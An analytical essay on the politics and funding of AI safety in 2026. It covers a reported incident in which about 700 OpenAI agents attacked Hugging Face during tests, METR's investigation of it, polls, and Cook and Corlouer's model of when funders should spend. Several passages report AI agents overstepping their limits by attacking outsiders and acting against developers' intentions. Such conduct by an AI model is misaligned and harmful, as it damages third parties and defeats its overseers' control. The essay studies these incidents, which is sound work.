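- **29 September.** President Donald Trump met senior executives of AI companies at the White House.

Amodei argued for slowing down because AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it, and because existing systems were misaligned enough to do catastrophic damage but not yet capable enough to do it. In November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

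The federal government did not act on the call. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage, the Associated Press reported in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026). The Senate was considering an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require developers to build systems that people can slow, pause or turn off. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw an opportunity for safety talks with Beijing.

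Commentators agreed that the incident was serious but proposed very different remedies. Slabe wanted a new criminal offence for companies whose AI agents cause preventable harm. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, pointed out that the models had not yet been released, so rules about what companies may sell would not have prevented the attacks. They called for government oversight of how companies develop and test AI. They also cited a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which tests had gone wrong.

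Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had attacked, argued that existing laws on computer crime were probably sufficient, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026). Victims of an accident often have particular moral authority, and Delangue used his to argue against new regulation.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the European Union's AI Act, which was already in force, required OpenAI to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

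### METR before the incident

METR was small but well connected. It had an operating budget of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million in 2025, according to Impala's charity database entry, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. No single source provided as much as half of its revenue.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a growing organisation. METR had recently hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another non-profit. It attributed this growth to generous donors and strong interest from candidates. The New York Times had also published a profile of METR.

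Before the incident, Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that its central constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers. Barnes added that fundraising partly limited recruitment because AI companies' pay was "skyrocketing". METR was competing for influence in an unusual way, since it had to bid for staff against the companies it wanted to check.

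METR had also been preparing for incidents like this one. Its Frontier Risk Report, published before the disclosure, documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had acted against the intentions of developers and users. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR proposed about a week after OpenAI's announcement, which was that companies keep systematic records of such cases and investigate the most serious ones in depth. In Kingdon's terms, METR had a solution ready when the policy window opened, and the proposal would have been much harder to write in a week without the earlier work.

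### Six days at OpenAI

The outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms on which they worked:

- They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August.
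- OpenAI did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000.
- OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what its agents had done.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms of the work.
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a recurrence were outside the scope.

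The original plan was a single two-day visit. Afterwards, the researchers had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and the company invited them back to clarify these and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, so OpenAI gave them a fuller set and a third visit. Their access grew because they were already inside the company and could say exactly what was missing. An organisation that had only read OpenAI's announcement could not have asked such precise questions.

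According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the investigation also revealed to the public that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, rather than one or two. This is one reason to think METR did more than provide reassurance for OpenAI.

But access on these terms can affect what an investigator writes. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that some of their decisions about drafting and redactions were influenced by the concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes. Readers cannot check this, since only OpenAI and the investigators have seen the full material.

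Denton's position was much stronger than METR's because a federal regulator and the White House backed him. METR could work at OpenAI only as long as OpenAI wanted it there, and it could not force the company to change anything.

### The contest over who checks the companies

METR's new prominence brought rivals and critics. On 18 September, Axios reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that several groups were competing to become the trusted evaluators of AI systems while companies waited for legislation or further White House action.

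The White House preferred that the industry police itself, within a framework that was already voluntary. An official said that the companies had the most expertise and should first agree among themselves on what they wanted. The official added that if the companies thought the situation was so dire, they had every right and ability to "throttle their models".

The official was deferring to established organisations, but these were the AI companies rather than the safety groups that philanthropists had funded. The reasons included the companies' technical expertise and their control over the models. Blame lowered trust in Albertson and Gadarian's experiments, but here officials still treated the companies that had caused the incidents as the ones to consult. A wish to avoid new regulation would also explain the White House's position.

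The alternatives to industry self-policing and the existing safety groups were varied:

- **Commercial evaluators.** Many companies already test AI for clients, among them the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen. Eric Syphard, its head of AI, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.
- **Rival laboratories.** Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models. Some observers thought this unlikely because they compete so fiercely.
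- **A celebrated individual.** A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack, whom admirers regard as a "coding god".

The call for Carmack supports one part of the claim, because somebody looking for a trustworthy evaluator named a person famous for programming. But it was only a suggestion on social media, and a reputation for brilliant code is weak evidence of an ability to organise inspections of several large companies.

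Critics said that METR was too close to the companies it would be checking and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much work on AI risk. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives had similar worries about existing safety groups in general.

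METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at leading companies are well suited to evaluating those companies' models.

METR's funding rules support its reply about money. METR does not accept donations from employees of leading AI companies. This is stricter than the policy Barnes had described, which allowed donations from employees below senior level if they made up less than half of METR's funding. However, METR uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, which would be difficult to replace with donations.

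The objection about personal ties is harder to answer. Hiring from Anthropic gives METR people who know how such a company works, but each such hire gives critics another example of those ties. Within a month of its report, METR had faced some of the suspicion that Cook and Corlouer expect growing influence to attract.

On 31 August, METR (2026) also disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others had probed its systems. METR believed that neither group had obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. An initial check found no evidence that AI agents had attacked outsiders during METR's tests. Prompt disclosure probably helps an evaluator's reputation for honesty, although METR disclosed these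 incidents months after they happened.

METR gained access despite the criticism. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that access is not enough and that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

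OpenAI's proposal for reporting incidents gives outside auditors a role in the more complex cases, but it is voluntary. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Axios that such steps were good but depended on the companies' "goodwill". METR's most official role is a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, which provides a small part of METR's income.

### What the polls show

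Public concern about AI was already high before July, and most measures of it hardly changed afterwards. The best comparison is between two Quinnipiac polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, 55% of 1,397 American adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In the September poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the figure was 53%. The largest change had come earlier, as the figure was only 44% in April 2025.

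Views on the pace of development were also stable. In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026), and published the results in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question on 24–28 September. Labow (2026) reported that poll in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

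Other figures come from YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| View | Before the disclosure | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 63% (February, Pew Research Center); 71% (May, YouGov) | 64% (September, Labow) |
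| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March, Quinnipiac University Poll) | 53% (September, Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| There should be more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025, Navigator Research) | 66% (October, Navigator Research) |
| AI is one of the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025, Navigator Research) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October, Navigator Research) |

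The first row may overstate concern in September. In Pew's poll 16% of people were not sure, while almost everybody in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. Among those with an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75% in February and 65% in September. The two organisations worded their questions differently, so these figures are not good evidence of a fall, but they show no sign of a rise.

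Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on AI. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 76% and 54% in the AP-NORC poll. If the gap is real, AI is starting to resemble the issues on which anxious people turn to one party, although neither party has an obvious advantage. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

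Fear for human survival also predates the incident. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten it. Among registered voters in August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans already believed that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on a YouGov survey. The two questions measure different things, because people can believe in a distant possibility without worrying about it.

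AI did become more important relative to other issues. The share of people who put it among their top five tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, and most of the increase came after August. This timing fits the September warnings from company leaders better than the July disclosure. Campaigning before the midterm elections may also explain part of the increase, since data centres had become an issue in some major races. AI still came far behind the cost of living, which 61% of people chose.

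In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. When asked what American companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want companies to slow development but not stop it.

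Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Body | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

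This is a good result for organisations like METR, but it shows a preference for a type of organisation rather than for METR itself. A respondent who chose independent experts might have had a university professor in mind, and might reject METR on learning where its staff used to work. There is also no figure from before July to show whether the incident raised trust in such experts.

Trust in the companies had also been low earlier. In September, 74% of people in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In May, 78% of the 2,064 adults surveyed by CBS News (2026) already thought that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. In a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, 27% of respondents trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

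The public and the White House therefore preferred opposite solutions. Most people distrusted the companies' leaders, while officials wanted the companies to organise their own supervision. An organisation may gain public sympathy from an alarm but no say over policy.

### Klonick's objection

Klonick argues that the real lesson of the breach is that "self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes", rather than that AI "went rogue". On this view, an alarm can do harm if the people raising it benefit from how others understand it.

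AI companies have at least two possible reasons to exaggerate the danger. A company that describes its model as powerful enough to break into another firm is also advertising what the model can do. And if the danger seems exotic, officials will depend on the few companies that understand the technology. Cook and Corlouer describe this kind of deference, but here it benefits the organisations that created the danger.

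In a related complaint, Millar argues that warnings of human extinction, because they always concern the future, draw attention and money away from harms that engineers and regulators could already reduce, such as deception, misinformation and overreliance on machines. He finds it odd that Amodei and Altman warn of AI escaping control one day when their own companies' reports describe AI agents that the companies had already failed to control.

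Some evidence suggests the alarm was more than hype. Several companies disclosed embarrassing failures, and outside investigators found that the attack on Hugging Face was larger than people had thought. The incident was real even if the companies gained from the attention. Amodei's six-week delay to training put Anthropic at some disadvantage, though the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay gained very little time.

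Klonick's point about the choice of remedy is harder to dismiss. If the main cause was careless testing, rules about how companies isolate and supervise their tests would help more than searching for signs that AI has developed hostile intentions. MacCarthy and Beier drew roughly this conclusion from the incidents, so alarm does not always lead people to the wrong fix. But an evaluator skilled at studying models' motives may gain influence from an alarm caused mostly by a badly secured computer network. METR proposes investigating both what motivated an agent and why the incident happened, which partly answers this objection.

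### A warning shot and a partial alarm

The incident did limited harm and pointed to a larger danger, so it was a warning shot. Whether it also worked as a fire alarm depends on the audience.

For people working in AI, it came close. By mid-September the heads of rival companies had publicly endorsed slowing down, and each knew the others had too. Researchers who had kept their doubts to themselves could see colleagues voicing them. This shift took almost two months and several further disclosures, so it resembles Grace's account of escalating concern more than a single alarm. It also fits her suggestion that a warning works best when someone with standing takes responsibility for it.

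The incident did not serve as an alarm for the federal government. Curi described the mood inside the White House in September as mostly business as usual, and the president openly rejected a slowdown. Most of the public was already worried, but people could see that those in charge were not.

The November elections may change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation became much more likely. Such legislation would still need Trump's signature. If Congress creates an official role for evaluators, it will have done so months after the incident, just as the nuclear industry set up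 INPO months after Three Mile Island.

The incident was not an alarm in Cook and Corlouer's sense, because funders could not infer from it when AGI would arrive. A funder who had saved money for the final months before AGI would have had no good reason to spend all of it in August.

### The four questions

1. Before the incident, METR had the confidence of AI companies, which gave it free use of their models, and of donors who were paying for it to grow. The public already distrusted the companies, but there is no measure of how far it trusted independent evaluators.
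2. METR gained access to OpenAI's records, a wide audience for its findings and places for six staff inside Anthropic. This supports the claim about established organisations, although METR was established only within a small field. The AI companies kept the most important decisions, and company leaders such as Amodei also gained a wider hearing for their warnings.
3. The direct cost was small. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and some further weeks on analysis, and the free use of OpenAI's models was worth about 5% of METR's 2025 budget. But METR could respond within days only because donors had paid for its staff and research beforehand. It also depended on an invitation from the company it was investigating, which no donor could have bought.
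4. METR's access was still growing three months after the disclosure. The budget figures end in 2025, so they do not show whether donations rose as well. Unlike INPO, METR has no insurers or regulator behind it in the United States, and OpenAI or Anthropic could decide not to invite it again.

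## How an expected alarm changes when money is spent and on what

Donors' earlier spending let METR respond quickly to the Hugging Face incident, and money held back for the alarm could not have had the same effect in time. But a funder who has spent everything before an alarm sounds cannot use the opportunities that the alarm creates. Cook and Corlouer used a model to weigh these two considerations. Their results favour faster spending than was usual in 2022, but the results for the alarm phase rely on a method that Cook later called "subtly problematic".

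### From money to the chance of success

The model tracks three stocks: money, research and influence. Unspent money earns interest:

yearly change in money = interest rate × money − spending on research − spending on influence

Cook and Corlouer start the fund at $4 billion, their estimate of the money committed to AI risk in 2022. The interest rate starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The initial rate is far above normal market returns because it reflects how quickly the wealth of donors in effective altruism had grown since 2015, partly through new donors.

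Spending adds to research in much the same way as it adds to influence, with diminishing returns and some decay, but without a competition factor. Research and influence then combine into preparedness, S:

S = [γ·R^ρ + (1−γ)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is research, I is influence, γ (gamma) is the weight on research, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. Preparedness determines the probability of success if AGI arrives at that moment:

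Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))

The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is around that point. In the medium-difficulty scenario, where l is 0.1, ten extra units of preparedness raise the chance from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%. They add less near the ends of the curve, raising a 90% chance to 96% and a 1% chance to less than 3%.

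The last input is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The user gives two points, such as a 50% chance by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060, and the software fits a smooth curve through them. For each year, it multiplies the chance that AGI arrives that year by the chance of success given that year's preparedness. It discounts the result by 2% a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes, and adds up the results for all years. Cook and Corlouer call this sum "utility", and it is roughly the overall probability that AGI goes well.

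Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2040. A slow spender has a 20% chance of success if it arrives in 2030 and a 50% chance if it arrives in 2040, so the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 32%, ignoring the discount. A fast spender with chances of 35% and 40% does better overall, at 37%, despite being less prepared for arrival in 2040.

### The schedules of 2022

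The main results assume no alarm. The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, and the gain in utility over always spending 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

| Median arrival of AGI | Success is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (gain 38%) | 30% (gain 39%) | 35% (gain 12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (gain 18%) | 12% (gain 15%) | 6–8% (gain 6%) |
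| 2050 | 15% (gain 12%) | 10% (gain 12%) | 5–9% (gain 2%) |

The last column gives ranges because Cook and Corlouer report slightly different figures in different places. The best spending rate is always faster when AGI arrives earlier, but greater difficulty lowers that rate if AGI is distant and raises it if AGI is close. When success is hard, the funder is on the flat bottom of the S-curve and does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, unless AGI is too close to leave time for saving.

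These results depend on the forecast, though less than one might expect. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compared two AGI forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039. A funder who went from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, and changed its spending to match, gained 35–40% in utility, judged by its new beliefs. Changes in confidence of less than 10 percentage points in either forecast made little or no difference. An event like the July 2026 incident, which might make a funder only slightly more confident that AGI is near, would therefore not justify a new spending schedule on its own.

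### What funders spend now

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders concerned with AI risk were spending at most 3% of their capital a year in 2022. The amounts have since grown several times over. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list that its compilers keep up to date, gives these figures for the five largest funders in mid-2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
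| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

With the smaller funders included, the totals are roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some of this money passes through two funders, and many of the entries are guesses based on public information.

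The share of their capital that this represents is harder to estimate. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer assumed that a sixth of Open Philanthropy's $17.8 billion, or about $3 billion, was for AI. Spending $1 billion a year would be 34% of that sum, or 11% if half of the $17.8 billion were for AI. Both rates use an outdated total. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, now has more assets and wants to spend them faster. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's total spending on all causes rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion. Its AI spending is probably now within the range that the 2022 schedules recommended.

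The newest money is being spent far more slowly. The OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion in OpenAI shares, according to the newsletter The Counterfactual, so $250 million is about 0.14% of its assets. Even if only 15% of those assets were for AI safety, the spending rate would be below 1%. The 2026 essay *We need unhobbled donors* notes that the foundation has committed $25 billion to its causes without saying by when. The essay also criticises the Future of Life Institute for paying out about $30 million in 2025 from an endowment of several hundred million. That criticism is weaker by Cook and Corlouer's standard, since $30 million would be 10% of a $300 million endowment and 5% of a $600 million one.

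Much of this wealth could also lose its value before anyone spends it. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as effective altruism's capital in October 2022 belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, Coefficient Giving has warned that much of its expected future funding depends on the value of "extremely volatile assets". A reserve held mostly in AI company shares could shrink in an alarm, for instance if governments responded by restricting those companies.

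### What an alarm adds

Cook and Corlouer then ran the model with an alarm. A funder who could spend 10% of its remaining money over a six-month alarm phase had 36% more utility than one with no alarm. If the funder could spend 20% over a full year, the gain was 56%. Starting with 50% more money and no alarm raised utility by only 22%. In both alarm cases, the best schedule also had more spending before the alarm, which Cook and Corlouer call perhaps unexpected.

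The funder doesn't save for the alarm it expects, probably because the spending exponents for the alarm phase are very low. Having twice as much money when the alarm sounds raises the rate at which the funder gains influence by only 7%, and the rate for research by 3.5%. A tenth of a given sum buys about 80% as much influence as the whole. The funder therefore gets most of the benefit of an alarm even if it has little money left. The extra preparedness it expects from the alarm phase can also move it towards the steep part of the S-curve, where research and influence bought earlier are worth more.

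If alarm spending is more productive than this, the effect may reverse. In November 2022 Cook added a simulation to Cook and Corlouer's report that drew most of the inputs at random from wide ranges and used the same returns to spending before and during the alarm. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook expected these rates to be higher without the option of spending after an alarm. Cook has also written that if there will be many good opportunities after an alarm, the main schedules probably include too much early spending.

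Whether an expected alarm should make a funder spend faster beforehand depends on how much an additional dollar achieves once the alarm has sounded. Neither the model nor the historical cases measure that.

### A two-period example

A simpler calculation than Cook and Corlouer's isolates the effect of feedback. A funder has a budget of 1 and cares only about its final influence. It spends a share s before the alarm, which gives it influence of √s, and the remaining 1 − s during the alarm. Spending has diminishing returns in both periods, with an exponent of 0.5, and there is no interest, decay or competition.

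With a feedback exponent α below 1, final influence follows from the same equation as before:

I_end^(1−α) = (√s)^(1−α) + (1−α)·√(1−s)

When α is 1, the quantity to maximize is √s × e^√(1−s). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best share s satisfies s^(1+α) = 1 − s for every α in the table. The last column gives the best share when the alarm has a 50% chance of happening and the reserve is wasted if it doesn't.

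| Feedback exponent | Best share to spend early if the alarm is certain | If the alarm has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 79% |
| 1 | 62% | 77% |

Feedback increases the benefit of spending early when the alarm is certain, because early influence makes every later dollar more effective. If the alarm may never come, the risk of wasting the reserve raises the share spent early to about 80%, but feedback now lowers that share slightly.

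The reversal happens because feedback makes both kinds of spending more valuable. Suppose a funder spends 80% early and faces a 50% chance of an alarm. Without feedback, a little more money in either period adds expected influence at a rate of 0.56 per unit of budget. With α at 1, the rate rises to 0.72 for early spending, which gains from feedback only if the alarm sounds, and to 0.78 for the reserve, which now multiplies a large stock of influence. A strong advantage for established organisations is therefore a reason to build such an organisation, but it can also be a reason to keep money to support it in an emergency.

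The best share to spend early depends much more on the probability of the alarm than on the feedback. Lowering that probability from 100% to 50% raises the best early share by 15 to 30 percentage points, while going from no feedback to an α of 1 changes it by at most 12. The early share doesn't need to be exact. If the alarm is certain and α is 0.3, a funder who spends 80% early instead of 55% ends up with 5% less influence, while one who keeps no reserve ends up with 30% less.

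This last figure overstates the value of small reserves, because the square root makes the first dollar of alarm spending extremely productive. In practice an organisation may need millions to do anything useful in an emergency. The example also omits interest and decay, which favour waiting, and rising competition, which favours buying influence early.

### The unit of money

The economist Philip Trammell reviewed the model and found that the value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depended on the unit used for money. This error arises because Cook and Corlouer represent worse returns during the alarm by lowering the spending exponent.

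Suppose the funder has $4 billion when the alarm sounds and spends a tenth of it over the next six months. If half of that goes to influence, the funder is spending on influence at a rate of $400 million a year. The table shows what happens when the exponent falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

| Unit | Before: exponent 0.2 | Alarm phase: exponent 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of dollars | 400^0.2 = 3.31 | 400^0.1 = 1.82 | 0.55 |
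| Billions of dollars | 0.4^0.2 = 0.83 | 0.4^0.1 = 0.91 | 1.10 |

The same money buys 45% less influence per year in the alarm phase than before it if spending is measured in millions, but 10% more if it is measured in billions. This happens because the two phases are assumed to be equally productive when spending equals one unit, so choosing the unit determines, without any evidence, the level of spending at which they are equal.

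Cook accepted the criticism but replied that it does not affect the main schedules, which contain no alarm spending. The model also uses millions as its unit, so the lower exponent at least reduces returns, as Cook and Corlouer intended. But the gains of 36% and 56% depend on the choice of unit, as does the finding that an alarm favours faster spending beforehand.

Cook's proposed correction keeps the exponent the same in both phases and multiplies the result by a constant, k. With a k of 0.55, alarm spending would achieve 45% less at every level, whatever the unit. If the exponent stayed at 0.2, doubling the money spent at the alarm would raise influence gained by 15% instead of 7%. For research, where the exponent before the alarm is 0.3, the increase would be 23% instead of 3.5%. Holding a reserve would therefore look considerably better, and the funder might save more before the alarm.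 Cook has not computed the corrected results.

### When several funders hold reserves

Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. A single funder can look for the best spending schedule, but when there are several, each one's best schedule depends on what the others do, so the problem becomes one of game theory.

In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studied such a game between funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient funders also gain a first-mover advantage, since they can spend on what they prefer and leave later spending to the patient ones. By this reasoning, a patient funder has a reason to save more when others are spending heavily on AI safety now.

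That conclusion changes if everyone holds a reserve for the same moment. Suppose 100 people have the skills to work as independent evaluators inside AI companies during the alarm phase. Two organisations with $10 million each could pay them $200,000 each. If ten organisations each brought $10 million, the same people would cost $1 million each, and there would still be only 100 evaluators. The competition factor in Cook and Corlouer's model does not capture this, because the user sets its level for the alarm phase regardless of how much other groups have saved.

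Each organisation could avoid the rush by hiring shortly before the others, but if they all did this, the price would start to rise before the alarm. Funders with the same goal would do better to agree in advance on who will pay for what. They lose little if another of them hires the evaluator they wanted, but much more if an AI company or an industry campaign group does.

Cook thought the single-funder assumption worked well enough because the people who fund work on AI risk share a goal. The project began as a study of funding to prevent extreme suffering caused by AI, where one funder dominates. The shared-goal argument was more convincing in 2022, before the OpenAI Foundation became one of the largest funders. METR cannot take the foundation's money without compromising its independence, so a dollar from the foundation is not interchangeable with one from an unconnected donor, even if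 both want AGI to go well.

### What a reserve could buy

Cook and Corlouer assume that money buys hardly any research in the alarm phase. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ajeya Cotra instead described a critical final period in which AI systems would be doing much of the research, and a funder could pay for thousands of them to work on safety, defences against pandemics or the terms of an international agreement. Cotra, who has since moved to METR, was then a senior adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving and was considering what it would need to do to spend billions of dollars on AI labour in that period.

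Under Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.05, ten times as much money buys 12% more research. If a funder can hire AIs as researchers as easily as it rents computers, the same increase might buy several times as much research. To allow for this, Cook and Corlouer suggest that anyone who expects capable AI assistants should assume high returns to research in the alarm phase. The case for a large reserve depends heavily on this assumption.

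Cotra pointed to several obstacles:

- **Access.** The leading company might keep its best models to itself, or charge so much that outsiders could not afford them. Cotra expected the best models to be on sale at the beginning of the period, because several companies would still be competing closely, and was unsure about later.
- **The price of computing.** If demand for chips soared, a reserve in cash would buy much less. A funder could protect itself by holding shares in chip makers, or by owning chips and renting them out until it needed them.
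- **Slow decisions.** At Coefficient Giving, a junior member of staff typically proposed a grant and two to four layers of managers approved it. Nobody had worked out how to approve a billion dollars for a single line of work.
- **Fear of a false alarm.** The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, imagined spending $10 billion on what turned out not to be an emergency and having nothing left. Cotra agreed that this fear could lead a funder to hesitate for too long.
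- **Steps that money cannot speed up.** Diplomats still have to meet, factories take time to build, and a hard theoretical problem may require several insights in sequence.

In Wiblin's summary of the October 2025 interview, the critical period lasts perhaps a year or less. *We need unhobbled donors* reports that good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. A funder that slow could still be deciding on its first grant when Cook and Corlouer's six-month alarm phase ends. Deciding the process and the likely recipients beforehand may therefore be worth more than a larger reserve.

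A hedge in technology shares also protects against only one kind of alarm. If AI begins to automate research and demand for chips surges, the shares should rise along with the price of what the funder needs to buy. If the alarm is a disaster that leads governments to halt AI development, the shares could fall just as the funder wants to pay for policy work. A funder preparing for both would need some cash or bonds as well.

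Influence is harder to buy late. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers, journalists and AI companies, and that a dollar in 2028 will buy less than a dollar in 2026. It adds that an American donor can legally give a political campaign at most $7,000, so a campaign needs many donors and cannot rely on one rich one. Cotra likewise thought that funders should start early on anything with a long lead time, including physical infrastructure and getting people used to the idea of a treaty. The essay's author works on AI safety policy and communications, a field that would benefit from faster giving, but Imperial College's thirteen years of preparation before Covid-19 support the point about trust.

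Cook has also come to favour more aggressive giving, and described "dumping" money at the last minute as a bit silly. One reason is that, in Cook's view, money a funder still holds after AGI probably won't be useful.

### Spending on an alarm that may be false

The model has no false alarms, although the fear of one helps explain why its funder can spend only 10% of its money by default. A real funder might spend its reserve on a false alarm and have nothing left for the true one.

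A small extension of the two-period example shows how cautious to be. Suppose an alarm sounds and the funder gives it a probability p of being real. If it is false, the real one will come later, and the funder will recognise it. With square-root returns and no feedback, it should now spend this share of its reserve:

p² ÷ (p² + (1−p)²)

| Probability that the alarm is real | Share of the reserve to spend now |
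|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 90% |

Cook and Corlouer's default share of 10% would suit a funder who gave the alarm a 25% chance of being real. The share rises steeply around 50%, so a funder whose estimate goes from 25% to 75% should switch from spending very little to spending nearly everything. It is therefore useful to decide in advance what evidence would justify such a change. Companies' own reports of how much AI speeds up their research are one possible source. Cotra wanted regular reports of this kind because she thought scores on standard tests alone would not lead anyone to sound an alarm.

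Money spent on a false alarm is only partly wasted, because research lasts and some of the influence would remain if the real alarm came within a few years. An organisation that had publicly endorsed the false alarm might also lose credibility, although evidence from weather warnings suggests this loss is often small.

### Research or influence

Most of the 2022 schedules split spending about equally between research and influence. That split depends on how well one can substitute for the other. Suppose the two have equal weight, and compare a funder who has 16 units of research and 4 of influence with one who has 10 of each.

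| Substitutability | Preparedness with 16 research and 4 influence | With 10 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (ρ = 1) | 10.0 | 10 |
| Cook and Corlouer's default (ρ = 0.3) | 8.6 | 10 |
| Very poor (ρ = −10) | 4.3 | 10 |

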